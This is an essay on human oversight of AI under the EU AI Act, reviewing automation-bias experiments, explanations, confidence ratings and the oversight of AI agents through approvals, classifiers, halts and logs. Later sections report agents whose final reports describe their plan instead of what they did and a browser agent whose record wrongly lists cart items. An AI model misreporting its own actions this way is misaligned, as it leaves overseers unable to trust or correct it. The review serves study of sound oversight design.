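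Financial incentives may explain some of this, because the professionals earned more if the applicant they chose performed well. For most of them, following either model every time would have paid better than their own choices, so someone who rejected the generic model's advice on principle could expect to earn less.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described a similar pressure at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and when the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company's interests first. They also wanted guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

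The EU Policy Lab (2025), also part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That conclusion is reasonable for overseers paid only for performance, but the experiment does not show what they would do if their employer rewarded them for preventing discrimination.

### Doctors and planted errors

Medical trials measure more directly whether overseers catch errors, because researchers can plant the errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

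*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors scored an average of 84.9% with unchanged AI advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

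Some studies suggest that wrong AI advice can make people less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a radiography study in which participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4.

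*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience helped but did not fully protect them.

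In the radiography study, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them readier to defend it. This is a plausible explanation for the gap between a loss of 5 points and one of 60, but the two studies also differed in their tasks, participants and errors.

Planted errors are also far more frequent than the real errors of a good system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used a working model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, a pathologist did harm by adopting the model's error, a rate of one in ten model errors and about one in 440 observations overall.

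By contrast, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. Both results can be true, because automation bias can cause a large share of a small number of errors.

### Better than people alone, but often worse than the AI

The largest summary of experiments on people working with AI is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents find the papers, extract the figures and update the averages. By 26 October 2026 it had pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI.

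People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium effect. But only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the combination performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The same researchers found the same pattern in 2024, in 370 results that mostly concerned older kinds of AI. People and AI together did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, which makes the pattern more credible. However, results varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

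The 2024 average combines two opposite results. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people and AI together beat the better of the two by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example where the AI was stronger: the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. People were much more accurate with help, but they also replaced many right answers with wrong ones.

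The finding that people do better with AI supports giving the system to a benefits office whose officials would otherwise decide alone. If the office would otherwise let the system decide alone, adding an official does not improve the result on average when the system is more accurate than its overseers.

Dividing the work differently does not necessarily solve this. Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI system assess cases separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two views. According to the summary of the trial in *AI Consilium* (2026), the clinicians did better than with conventional resources, but clinicians and AI together did not reliably beat the AI alone.

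These averages are still an imperfect measure of oversight. They often count every mistake equally, so an overseer who prevents one fatal dose but introduces errors into three trivial decisions would appear to do more harm than good. Participants also usually see the same data as the AI, so the averages provide little evidence about overseers who can obtain new facts.

### Overrides in two public offices

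Override rates from deployed systems show what overseers do in practice. From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 questions, and the profile determined what help they could get. Officials could change the result, but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The foundation attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

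Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, so the override rate does not show how many errors officials missed. But if officials had corrected every error with so few overrides, the software must have chosen the right profile more than 99% of the time based on 24 answers, which is hard to believe. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

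Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a risk score for each call, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In 2020 De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores shown with the ones the software should have produced. They found that staff followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

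Nobody had told the hotline staff about the fault, but the caller's account and the family's records let them notice when a score did not fit. The Polish officials also met the people concerned, so contact alone does not explain the difference. The two offices cannot be compared exactly without a count of wrong profiles in Poland, but together they show that overseers sometimes catch errors, though not reliably.

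### Explanations of single outputs

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles to see whether explanations improve decisions. People given AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help. But in data from 7,706 participants, adding an explanation produced only a small gain over AI advice alone.

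The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed the factors that counted most, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the result. AESIA prefers the last type, which may help families who are refused, but there is little evidence that it makes overseers more accurate. Haag also found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller.

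Explanations can even do harm. In a series of experiments published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw how it calculated them. Participants who saw a transparent model with few factors were better at anticipating its predictions.

However, people who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, which occurred on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, since people with more numbers on the screen may have paid less attention to the apartment's unusual features. The result counts against the assumption that a readable model is easier to oversee, although the participants were not property professionals.

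An experiment with specialists looks more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 real cases each. A control group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
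|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 points, not significant | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Doctors followed the AI's wrong diagnoses just as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it (last column). This does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors. The AI was also somewhat more accurate when it reasoned step by step.

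That format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right. But the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The gain is real, but it seems to come largely from better use of good advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind. Explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, since their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between the two.

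References to sources can similarly help overseers correct some errors and lead them into others. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians from 21 countries an assistant that cited medical literature for its answers to dermatology questions. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the assistant's replies, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

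A citation that looks convincing can lead an expert away from the right answer. When physicians were wrong and the assistant was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if a citation seemed to support it and 34% if none did. When physicians were right and the assistant was wrong, they resisted its answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so harder questions could account for part of the difference.

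Visual explanations do not reliably help overseers catch AI errors either. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

Explanations seem to work best when people can check them against something they know. A radiologist can compare a claim about a shadow on the lung with the scan, but a recruiter who reads that "communication skills" lowered a candidate's score may have nothing to check that explanation against. The apartment experiment fits this pattern, since the extra numbers described the model and gave people no new facts about the apartment.

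### Error rates and confidence scores

Knowing when to be suspicious may help an overseer more than knowing how the system reasoned. In a trial reported in 2026, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic light rating the advice's likely accuracy. Three AI models from different families supplied the ratings.

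*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that doctors who saw a general accuracy figure and a traffic light alongside the advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the two together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because the accuracy figure is the same for all six cases and doctors cannot use it to identify the three in which the advice is wrong.

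The ratings also served as a second opinion from other models, so they would help less if all the models made the same mistake, for example because they had learned from similar data.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several forms of decision support and found that showing people the AI's confidence also helps. It significantly improved the match between their reliance and the AI's correctness, while written explanations left that match roughly unchanged. But the confidence scores need to be well calibrated, because a system that is 95% confident in its mistakes would mislead the overseer when she needs help.

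Telling overseers general facts about a system's errors has had mixed results. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people preselect job applicants on an AI dashboard. Those who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those who received general information, and people who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. However, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* recounts that clinicians in chest radiography followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

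One possible reason is that a warning to check works better when people have information to check against. The dashboard let people look up an applicant's details, while the clinicians had only the image and their own judgement. If so, it matters that Article 13 of the AI Act clearly requires overall accuracy figures but is much less demanding about information on individual cases, even though the evidence for providing that information is more promising.

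People can also benefit from knowing how a system works in general. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts could delegate prediction tasks to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately and made better choices about which tasks to delegate. The benefit appeared mainly when the explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from their own reasoning. However, the experts were deciding when to use the AI, which is easier than spotting an error in its output.

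### Warnings about automation bias, and training

An experiment from 2000 gives some support to the AI Act's emphasis on awareness of automation bias. In a flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about this bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the computer, but no less likely to miss a problem because the computer had not pointed it out.

This suggests that a trained recruiter might question a strange score but still overlook a good applicant whom the CV ranker never showed her. Two-person crews in the simulation made as many errors of each kind as people working alone. That is a reason for caution about the Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification, although the Act requires two separate checks, whereas the crews worked together.

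The trial in Pakistan shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training on AI. Because every participant had completed the training, the trial does not show whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done worse.

Practice with feedback may be more effective than a lecture. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 gave any participants the right answer after each case, and the typical study was one session of about 30 cases with no practice. Most of the research therefore measured people who had little chance to learn to tell when the AI was wrong.

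When participants received explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When participants received both explanations and feedback, the pair performed 0.30 standard deviations better, but that estimate comes from only 24 results and the true value could be slightly negative. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave feedback may also have differed from the others in other ways.

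If this pattern is right, it helps explain why explanations so often fail to help overseers. People can learn which explanations accompany good answers only by finding out whether the answers were right. In medicine, a biopsy may later confirm or refute a diagnosis. But a recruiter almost never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so she could supervise a CV ranker for years without improving. Planted errors of the kind AESIA recommends could provide the missing feedback as well as test her.

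### Authority, time and incentives

In most of these experiments, participants could accept or reject advice without anyone's approval. The experiments therefore provide much more evidence on whether people notice errors than on whether employers let them act. The best evidence on authority comes from real offices, where it was not randomly assigned. Polish officials were formally allowed to change a profile but reportedly feared doing so. Staff in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores despite needing approval.

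Researchers have studied responsibility more often than authority. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues made some participants answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and those participants showed less automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues only told participants that they were responsible for the decision, and this did not make them check more. Stating an overseer's responsibility in a job description may therefore have little effect if nobody asks the overseer to account for a decision.

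Accountability can also give overseers the wrong incentive. The professionals in the Commission's experiment were accountable for how well their chosen applicants performed, which gave them reason to accept discriminatory advice.

It is unclear whether having more time helps overseers catch AI errors. In 2024 Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without time pressure. In 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led the experts to abandon an initially correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

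The time needed to check an output may matter more than the deadline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify. An official with ten minutes per file may catch more errors if the income record is on her screen than if she has to request it from another office.

### Skill that may fade

Working with an AI system may also weaken an overseer's ability to catch errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find polyps during colonoscopies. They compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with 648 performed without it in the three months after.

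The share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If a loss of skill caused the drop, that loss appeared in only a few months.

But the study was observational. The mix of patients examined without AI may have changed once AI was available, or the doctors may have been busier, and statistical adjustment cannot exclude every such difference. The study also measured only how well the doctors did without AI, not whether they had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Doctors need that unaided ability when a system fails or when they have to judge whether it has missed something.

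The result is worrying for human oversight because better information would not prevent it. An official could know exactly how often the aid system errs with single parents and still lose her skill at assessing a family's finances. Regular work without the system might preserve that skill, but it would take up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

### The experiment nobody has reported

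None of these studies varied both information and the power to act, so none directly tests the claim that transparency and oversight make each other more effective. Kupfer and colleagues came closest, but they told some participants about system errors and others about their responsibility, and gave neither group both messages. Telling people they are responsible is also different from letting them change a result.

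The indirect evidence moderately supports the claim. Case-by-case accuracy ratings helped doctors who were free to reject the advice, and Polish officials seldom changed profiles they were formally allowed to change. But the two groups differed in almost everything else, so nobody can calculate from these results how much more the ratings would help if officials were less afraid.

A direct test would need four groups of overseers. Two would know the system's error rates and see a reliability rating for each case, and two would not. Within each pair, one group could change any result immediately, while the other would need a manager's approval. Researchers would count the errors that each group corrected and the correct results it overturned. The safeguards would be complementary if information improved the balance between these two counts more for overseers who could act without approval.

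Measuring how much one safeguard changes the other's effect requires about four times as many participants as measuring either safeguard's average effect with the same precision. This is because, with the same total number of participants and equal variation, the estimate of this interaction has twice the margin of error. A trial that needed 72 doctors to test accuracy ratings alone would need nearly 300 to detect an interaction of the same size.

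## AI agents and systems too fast for a person to follow

Most people in those experiments judged one output at a time, and nothing happened until they decided. An AI agent instead plans its own steps toward a given goal and carries them out with tools such as email, databases and web browsers, usually without asking a person about each step.

Suppose the supermarket chain replaces its CV ranker with a recruitment agent that reads applications, checks references, arranges interviews and sends rejections. If the agent takes 20 steps for each of 500 applications, a recruiter who spent 15 seconds checking each step would need about 42 hours. Other systems take few steps but act too fast for a person to follow. A system that protects an electricity network may have to disconnect a line within a tenth of a second, before an operator could read the alarm.

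The AI Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act regulates systems regardless of their architecture, so a recruitment agent is high-risk, just as a CV ranker is, and Article 14 applies to it.

AESIA's advice that a person approve every action would be hard to follow here. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users eventually stopped paying close attention to what they approved. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions,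 and that experienced users gave it more freedom.

The Act may not require approval of every step. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone who can intervene without taking part in every decision.

### What remains of the five abilities

The recruiter who oversees the agent keeps some of the abilities in Article 14(4), depends on logs and summaries for others, and loses some.

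| Ability | Still possible | Depends on logs and summaries | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor (a) | Knowing the agent's tested strengths and weaknesses | Noticing that something has gone wrong | Judging each step as it happens |
| Stay aware of automation bias (b) | Knowing that she may trust the agent too much | Checking whether her trust is justified | Nothing in principle |
| Interpret the output (c) | Reading a finished result, such as an interview list | Understanding how the agent arrived at it | Interpreting every intermediate result |
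| Disregard, override or reverse (d) | Not using the agent, or rejecting a finished result | Finding the steps that need reversing | Overriding each step in advance, and undoing irreversible ones |
| Intervene or stop (e) | Switching the agent off | Knowing when to do so | Stopping a step that is faster than her reaction |

Switching the agent off is also of limited use, because Article 14 requires it to halt in a safe state. If the recruiter stops the agent after it has sent 300 of 500 rejections and cancelled half the interviews, it is unclear what a safe state would be.

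In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that Article 14(4) presupposes a form of control that is hard to establish for agents. On their reading, it assumes that overseers can follow the relevant behaviour in real time, and that halting an agent or reversing its actions is technically feasible. They doubt both assumptions. Agents can act at superhuman speed, and several may interact. An emergency shutdown triggered by particular events works only if someone foresaw those events. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action.

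They also see a gap in transparency. Providers often build agents on another company's model, and the Act's disclosure rules for model developers are not detailed enough to support the oversight that Article 14 requires.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that deployers do not have to implement the oversight measures that providers specify. This seems too pessimistic, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, which contain those measures, and Article 26(3) is written on the assumption that deployers implement them.

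Their main argument is convincing for points (d) and (e), but the five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Nannini and colleagues take this to mean that the provider's risk assessment determines whether a person must be able to intervene before an action, and that a person need not approve the action in advance if other measures keep the residual risk acceptable.

### Limits, approvals, alerts and halts

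Some overseers already do much of their work before an agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. The developers set controls beforehand, planned the work with the agent, monitored it in real time and reviewed the results.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops the early part of this work into a theory. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she approved every reply, but if she reviewed only overall patterns, she might learn too late that it had been declining a student's requests for supervision.

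Baum and colleagues propose that the human overseer specify in advance what the agent may do, which commitments it must respect and when it must refer a matter to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules. They see this as an addition to real-time intervention, since the rules determine when the agent has to call her.

For the recruitment agent, one such rule could be that it must not reject anyone with a career break. Nannini and colleagues stress that written instructions cannot guarantee a model's behaviour, so the limit has to work outside the model. For example, the provider could have separate software block rejection emails to these candidates.

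Automatic halts can also limit harm that nobody foresaw, if they are triggered by the size of an effect rather than its cause. Gardhouse and colleagues are right that no one can list every event that should trigger a shutdown, but a halt after 50 rejections in an hour works whatever the reason for them.

Overseers can also approve only the consequential steps, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls action gating. This may leave few steps to approve. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. Of 355,942 actions, only 1,148 matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for a person to examine properly. The recruitment agent would have far more, because every rejection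 email it sends is irreversible.

Nannini and colleagues suggest that while one step awaits approval, the agent should suspend only the steps that depend on it. The agent could then keep arranging interviews for one job while a recruiter considers a rejection for another.

Software can also check an agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier has checked each action for most individual and team users since August 2026. It aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. This avoids approval fatigue, but the classifier is an AI system and can make mistakes. In a high-risk setting, someone would still have to decide what it should block, test how often it fails and handle the cases it passes on.

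An overseer who receives alerts must still decide when to interrupt. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used computers and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them without outside help, often within a few steps. They recovered from 55% of errors in desktop and browser tasks but only 33% in a separate set of web tasks. An overseer who responded to every error would therefore often interrupt an agent that was about to correct itself. The agents used models from 2025 and early 2026, so newer models may recover more often.

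Duan and colleagues recommend reserving intervention for errors that the agent is unlikely to correct. That makes sense when the agent types a name into the wrong field, but it is risky when the agent is about to submit the form. An alert system therefore also needs to account for what could happen before the agent corrects an error.

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a clause headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". In the table of contents from CEN/CENELEC, it follows the clauses on reaction time and on selecting measures, which suggests that a provider first works out how quickly a person would have to react and then deals with cases where nobody could react in time. The heading alone does not show whether the provider may then rely on other measures, must prove that they work equally well, or must leave the function out. The answer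 could determine whether a provider of the system that protects the electricity network can follow the standard.

### Reconstructing what the agent did

Transparency about the CV ranker informs a decision the recruiter has yet to make, but she often learns about the agent's decisions only after they have taken effect. She still needs the instructions for use to set sensible limits on the agent, but once it starts work, she depends on its records to reconstruct what happened and why.

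Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish an agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the software around it records the log automatically. They found that the final report mentioned only about one action in eleven, and that a language model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

A good summary leaves out routine steps, so the reports' brevity is less worrying than their failure to cover more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what the agent had done. An overseer who reads only the report may therefore be misled just when something unexpected has happened.

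More detailed records do not automatically solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant added two side dishes to the order. The agent's record listed all three items as being in the cart. The participant read and believed this, but the cart held only two of them.

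The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a 12-person study, participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

Overseers also struggle to judge when they need to look more closely. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed just 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

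Participants readily noticed defects that made the checks fail, and such a failure may have made them more careful for a short time. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the results favour alerts and scheduled inspections over relying on an overseer to sense when something is wrong.

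### A complete log that is no use

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can satisfy the letter of the recording duty in Article 12 and still fail to support oversight. In his example, two agents work for the same organisation. Agent A may read confidential documents about planned deals, and Agent B may send messages to a trading desk that must not receive this information. With invented details, the log could look like this:

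- 10:02, Agent A opened document 4417, permitted
- 10:05, Agent B sent a message to the trading desk, permitted

An overseer cannot tell from these two entries whether confidential information reached the traders, even though both are accurate and the organisation may be able to prove that nobody altered them. The log would also have to record that the document was confidential, that the desk was barred from seeing it, and whether the message drew on it. Checking each agent separately would not help either, because each did only what it was allowed to do.

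The chain's logs could also contain thousands of entries without showing whether human oversight was possible. For example, the entry "14:03, rejection sent, permitted" does not show whether a recruiter could have prevented the rejection. A useful record would show who had authority to cancel the rejection, when that person received it and how long the agent waited before sending it.

Janssen's central point is that nobody can recover a fact from a log that does not contain it. This follows from logic alone, but how often real logs omit needed facts is an empirical question. He has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions from increasingly informative records, but he has not reported results. He also notes that a log with all the necessary information could still be false, or could reach someone who responds too late.

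### Can better records replace intervention?

Records can often protect people from reversible harm, provided that someone reads them in time and has the power to undo the mistake. Suppose an AI agent only sorts job applicants into lists, and a recruiter reviews the lists every evening. If she finds 15 applicants wrongly listed for rejection, she can move them back before they notice anything. If she checks once a month, the jobs may already be filled. The frequency of review therefore matters as much as the quality of the log.

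Records cannot replace intervention when harm is irreversible. They can help explain why a patient received an overdose and help the provider prevent another, but they cannot undo the harm to that patient. Nannini and colleagues conclude that reviewing an action afterwards is not enough if its irreversible effects would make the residual risk unacceptable. They call for confirmation before high-impact actions, ways to undo them where feasible, and limits that the deployer can adjust.

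A delay can sometimes make an irreversible action temporarily reversible. If an agent holds every rejection email for 24 hours, a recruiter has time to cancel one. This would not work for an electricity network, where the delay itself could cause the damage. Protection there has to be built into the design, like the maximum dose on an insulin pump, because an operator could not react in time even with better logs and closer attention.

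Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better tools and transparency will not be enough. Explanations and logs require attention and critical judgement, which they say decline with long use of AI agents. They recommend breaks, rotation, regular work without the agent, and comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs. Good records are therefore not enough even when actions can be reversed, because the chain must also leave someone time to read them.

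### Whether to keep agents out of high-risk uses

In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues concluded that high-risk AI agents could not at the time be placed on the EU market if their behaviour drifted in ways the provider could not trace. Behaviour can drift, for example, when an agent builds up memories or finds new ways to combine its tools. A provider that cannot trace such changes cannot show that the agent is still the system it assessed before sale. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, so the conclusion describes what the requirements will demand rather than a ban already in force.

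Baum and colleagues reach a similar view on ethical grounds. For their form of oversight to work, people must be able to express the rules as reasons, compare the agent's behaviour with them and change them. In their view, the evidence on deployed agents suggests that these conditions are not yet met. They argue that if such oversight is necessary for high-risk agents, organisations should postpone deployment rather than lower the standard. They leave open whether deploying anyway would breach Article 14, because that depends on each system's risks, autonomy and context.

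The main reply is that the Act requires proportionate oversight, not control of every step. An agent with a fixed set of tools, traceable changes and strict limits may pose an acceptable risk even if nobody watches it continuously. A general ban would also rule out systems that protect people by reacting faster than a human can.

The reply depends on the substitutes working in practice. Baum and colleagues warn of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation documents its rules and inspections without changing what the agent does. They also limit their account to agents supervised by a single person, so it does not yet cover groups of agents or overseers who share responsibility.

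The objection is strongest for agents that can cause serious, irreversible harm that no built-in limit can contain. The recruitment agent does not have to be one of them, because the chain could let it rank applicants and arrange interviews while a recruiter checks rejections before they go out. But that check would not be enough if the provider cannot trace how the agent's behaviour changes, because the recruiter would not know whether the error rates in her instructions still applied.
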